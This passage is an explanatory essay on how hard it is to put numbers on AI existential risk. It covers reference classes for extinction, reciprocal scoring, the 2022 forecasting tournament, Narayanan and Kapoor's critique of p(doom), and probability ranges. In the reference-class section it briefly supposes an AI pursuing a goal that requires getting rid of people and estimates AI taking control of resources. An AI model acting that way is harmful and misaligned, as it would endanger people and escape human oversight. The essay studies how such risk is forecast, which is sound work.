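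Growiec and Prettner think the decision may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. In their table, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%, so who decides could matter more than the exact value of p(doom). In an earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Spreading better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the overall danger, because it could persuade such people to launch sooner.

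## Why the probabilities are hard to assign

Forecasters usually get probabilities by counting similar past cases, calculating from a theory, or relying on people with a good forecasting record. None of these methods works well for the long-run outcome of AI. Errors such as the multiple-stage fallacy and the unpacking effect make the estimates worse, but forecasters who avoided them would still lack the evidence they need.

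### Reference classes give very different answers

A reference class is a set of past cases that gives a starting probability for a new one. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Advanced AI fits loosely into many classes, and Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, worked through several of them. Depending on how one chooses and combines them, the starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 lies anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. These are the figures for a fifty-year period:

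| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism: chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Today's AI systems: chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products: share with a serious defect | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions: chance of human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
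| Newly capable species: share of other species they wipe out | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |

The low estimates come mainly from known threats. Freitas-Groff expects these estimates to understate the danger because an AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue a goal that requires getting rid of people. The high estimates come from what humans did to other animals. About half of large animal species died out soon after humans reached them.

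Even that one fact supports very different starting probabilities, depending on the class chosen. If humans are the only member of the class, the starting probability is 50%. If the class is the eight species of great ape, only one of which caused such extinctions, the probability is 6%. If the class is all 450 or so species of primate, the probability is 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff also counted past inventions that people could reasonably have feared would end humanity. None of them did, so the estimate relies on a standard formula for something that has not happened in n tries:

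1 / (2 + 2n)

Risk estimates based on past inventions depend on how the inventions are counted. Nine broad kinds of threatening invention give 5%, while about 80 separate inventions give 0.6%. The record also could not include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count it. Deaths from today's AI are an even weaker guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that there are too few to establish a trend, and that a trend would only describe current technology.

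This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. It matters less for deciding whether to take the risk seriously, since several of the classes give at least a few percent. The classes provide little support for a risk above 50%, so someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain has to rely on arguments about AI itself.

AI control looks much more likely than extinction on this approach. Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have, partly because governments, companies and humans have taken over large shares of the available resources. This fits the view that people could lose power but still survive, but it doesn't show that an AI in control would be misaligned.

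### Whether enhancement has a reference class

A future of enhanced humans has no obvious reference class. The nearest one in Freitas-Groff's study is inventions that might have transformed the world, of which about 14% did. But an invention can transform the world without enhancing anyone, and enhancement could become common without having so large an effect.

More specific classes lead to contradictory estimates. Suppose people have made 50 serious attempts to extend the maximum human lifespan, and all have failed. The formula above then gives the next attempt a 1% chance of success. Now suppose engineers have tried to match ten animal abilities, such as flight, and succeeded with nine. Radical life extension also belongs in this class, because some animals live much longer than people, and a version of the formula that allows for successes gives it an 86% chance.

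These counts are invented, but real ones would leave the same choice of class. The failed attempts all took place without advanced AI, so they are poor evidence about what people could do with it. The animal abilities are poor evidence about timing and about whether people would want the result. The choice of class matters even more for enhancement than for extinction, and estimates for enhancement have to rest mostly on arguments about biology, law and demand.

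### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Scoring past forecasts shows forecasters where they went wrong and helps other people decide whom to trust. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. But a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be scored before 2100, and if extinction happens, no one will be alive to score it. Old long-range forecasts don't help much either, because many are too vague to judge, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.

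*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes, which is to divide good forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and come close to the truth, their best guess at that group's answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

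The method can go wrong if people expect others to be lazy. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. They will all settle on the careful answer only if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and if everyone who does it reaches the same answer.

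The method seems to work for short-run questions. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to different rewards for forecasting ten things about four weeks ahead, including the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. People rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the real outcome, though slightly less accurate on a second measure. Both groups were clearly more accurate than people who could win a prize only by lottery.

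The last condition in the example, that careful people agree, is the one most likely to fail for AI. Sceptics and worried experts have argued for weeks and still given estimates that differed more than a hundredfold. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who privately expects a 20% risk but knows that the other group will say 1% has to predict 1% to win. The method can therefore measure how well people understand one another's views, but not whose view is right.

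### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used ordinary scores for questions that resolve by 2030 and reciprocal scores for later ones. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts alone, discussed them with others in their own group, and then discussed them in mixed teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the results the "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes, but adds that they may not be correct.

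Participants with high reciprocal scores were less worried about AI. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organisers, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but the median among the best-scoring fifth of experts, only five people, was 0.24%. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may only mean that they know one another well.

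By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

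Participants also expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance much faster than those technologies did, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

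Participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the results give no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI to the experts' estimate of 3%.

Underestimating AI progress explains only part of that gap. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median from about 0.2% to 1% when they had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate with that assumption was still lower than the experts' estimate without it. The main disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, and the tournament, whose next questions resolve in 2030, has not yet tested that.

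### Why good outcomes are harder to estimate than extinction

Extinction is easy to define, however many causes it might have. Good outcomes are more varied, and some may be impossible to describe in advance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies the term "radical uncertainty" to AI, meaning that people can't conceive of all the relevant events, let alone assign probabilities to them. Forecasters can put unforeseen outcomes in a catch-all category, but nobody can say how much of it would be good.

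Forecasters' values also affect their estimates, for example when they decide whether people who slowly merge with AI have been displaced by it. This is a smaller problem than the lack of evidence, because forecasters could remove much of the confusion by agreeing on clear definitions.

The hardest requirement to meet is that a good future has to last. Extinction has to happen only once, whereas a good future must escape ruin every year. If the risk of losing it is r a year, the chance that it lasts for t years is

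(1 − r)^t

With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or 37%.

| Yearly risk | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The bottom row is roughly the natural risk of extinction, which researchers have estimated from how long humans and related species have survived. Human-made risks are almost certainly higher, but nobody knows whether they will stay high. Over the very long run, whether the risk keeps falling matters more than its present level. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% would leave no chance of surviving forever, but if that risk shrank by a hundredth of its level each year, the chance would be about 90%.

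We would learn the yearly risk very slowly from experience. A 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a risk of about 0.01% a year, and a 30% chance requires about 0.12%. The chance of a first century without disaster is 99% at the lower risk and 89% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would, after 100 safe years, give the lower one only a 53% chance of being right.

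### When a forecast changes the outcome

The outcome also depends on what people do, which may depend on the forecast. Suppose that governments act only if experts put the risk at 20% or more, and that acting cuts the true risk from 30% to 5%. If experts announce 30%, governments act and the risk falls to 5%. If they announce 5%, governments don't act and the risk stays at 30%. No number the experts could publish would be accurate.

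Publishing two forecasts, one with government action and one without, solves this problem, but comparing them can mislead readers about whether the action helps. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Without a halt to its development, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if AI is hard to control and 2% if it is easy, and a halt would halve either figure. Governments order a halt in 60% of the hard cases, because accidents have alarmed them, and in 10% of the easy ones. Catastrophe then follows 17% of halts but only 14% of decisions not to halt. Halts look harmful because governments order most of them when AI is hard to control, even though a halt reduces the risk in both cases.

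Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates, which are most likely when a pandemic is already severe. They recommend asking forecasters what would happen if a policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. Asking the question this way removes much of the problem for a policy like a halt, but it works less well for human enhancement, because decades of other decisions would affect whether enhanced people made any difference.

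For some dangers, analysts can estimate the risk if people do nothing, which avoids having to predict how people will respond. They can calculate how often large asteroids hit the Earth without asking whether anyone would deflect one. As a reader of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor remarked, AI has no such baseline, because it doesn't exist unless people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A forecast can still state which policy it assumes, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But a p(doom) given without that assumption leaves unclear what its author expects people to do.

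### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor draw on these difficulties to argue that a state should not impose burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models, on the basis of a probability that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that a forecaster has to justify the probability, and they see only three ways to do so.

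An inductive estimate relies on past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is never a single correct reference class, even for car accidents, but the choice there might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. They think animal extinctions and past industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. That goes too far, because the sudden arrival of a more capable species has some bearing on the question. But a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 supports their claim that past cases can't justify a particular number.

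A deductive estimate follows from a theory, and asteroid risk can be estimated this way. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would ruin farming worldwide. No comparable theory covers AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores many pathways to disaster but gives no way to convert its scores into a probability of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner's decision tree has a sound formula, but people still have to guess its inputs.

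That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at less than a hundredth of that. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there is one, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety.

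They also argue that a good track record can't show who is right about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never says less than 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for a common scoring rule to reveal the better one.

This exaggerates the difficulty. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,100 would be enough. But the tournament has resolved only 38 questions, so the practical conclusion still holds. It applies mostly to extinction, since few people think that prosperity or radical enhancement has a one-in-a-million chance.

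Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in the essay that if anyone's estimates deserve trust, the superforecasters' do, and that even those may be far too high. A year later, the tournament's results showed that, overall, superforecasters had been no more accurate than experts and had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. These results concern capabilities, so they don't prove that superforecasters underestimate the risk of extinction, but they remove the main reason for preferring the superforecasters' figures.

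### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states it. A person with 40 years left who would accept AI for a chance to live 56 more years is acting as if the risk of immediate death were below 29%. A researcher developing a method of AI risk assessment similarly argued, in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, that people care about p(doom) only because it affects what they would give up to reduce the danger.

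This is right, but the person's choice shows only that they treat the risk as below 29%. They may have no evidence for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that they object to governments using such numbers to restrict other people, not to private forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice relies on a judgement of probability, because they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable principle about liberty, but developers who build a dangerous technology also impose risks on other people, so the principle doesn't settle who should have to prove what.

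Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, maintains in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. The best reason to agree is that people can use the same word for very different levels of risk, and the difference becomes clear only when they give numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as proof that people misread numbers, since they would use the word only for a risk about a thousand times smaller. But without the number, nobody would have known that Khan and they meant such different things by optimism.

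Some uses of forecasts don't require an agreed probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares AGI forecasts to the scenarios of defence planners, who prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing how likely it is. According to the review, the field has no resolved forecasts to learn from, and rewording a question can move the expected date by 10 to 15 years. The review still treats the shift towards earlier dates as informative because it appears across different methods.

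Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest gains in forecasting, limited to the next one to five years, could save a huge number of lives in expectation. Such gains would help people prepare for the next generation of AI, but would help little in estimating whether a good future lasts 1,000 years.

### Ranges of probability

A middle course is to give a range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side and at most four have a star, so the chance of rolling a star is between 17% and 67%. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the upper one Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 100%. A single estimate of 33%, based on the three visible sides, would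 not show how uncertain the chance is.

Two people can give the same p(doom) with very different amounts of evidence. Someone who says 25% might have strong evidence that a quarter of possible futures end in disaster, or might have very little evidence, which points three to one against disaster. Lohn therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

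When probabilities are given as ranges, it is sometimes impossible to say which of two outcomes is likelier. Suppose a die's six sides are hidden and each has either a star or a blank. There could be four stars and two blanks, or one star and five blanks, so you can't rank either result above the other. This is different from thinking them equally likely. Similarly, someone might find any probability from 15% to 45% reasonable for ordinary prosperity and any from 10% to 50% reasonable for a future of enhanced humans. Some of these estimates make prosperity likelier and others make enhancement likelier, so this person should decline to rank them. They could still rank both above an outcome with a range of 1% to 3%.

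The ends of a range are guesses too, and a range from 0% to 100% would be correct but useless. Combining ranges is difficult. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are undecided about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, a standard rule for combining their opinions gives 4%. Christiano's warning that his figures had "0.5 significant figures" is a less formal way of giving a range, and it may be enough for most purposes.

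Wide ranges need not prevent a decision. Suppose the chance of a good future is somewhere between 30% and 60%, and a policy would add 5 percentage points whatever the true chance is. The new range, 35% to 65%, overlaps heavily with the old one, but the policy is better on every estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for policies like this, which help whether the risk is high or low. It is harder to choose between launching AI soon, with a 30% to 70% chance of a good future, and waiting, with a 40% to 60% chance. If the two chances can vary separately, neither option is better on every estimate. A cautious person would wait because the worst case is better, while someone hoping for the best case would launch.
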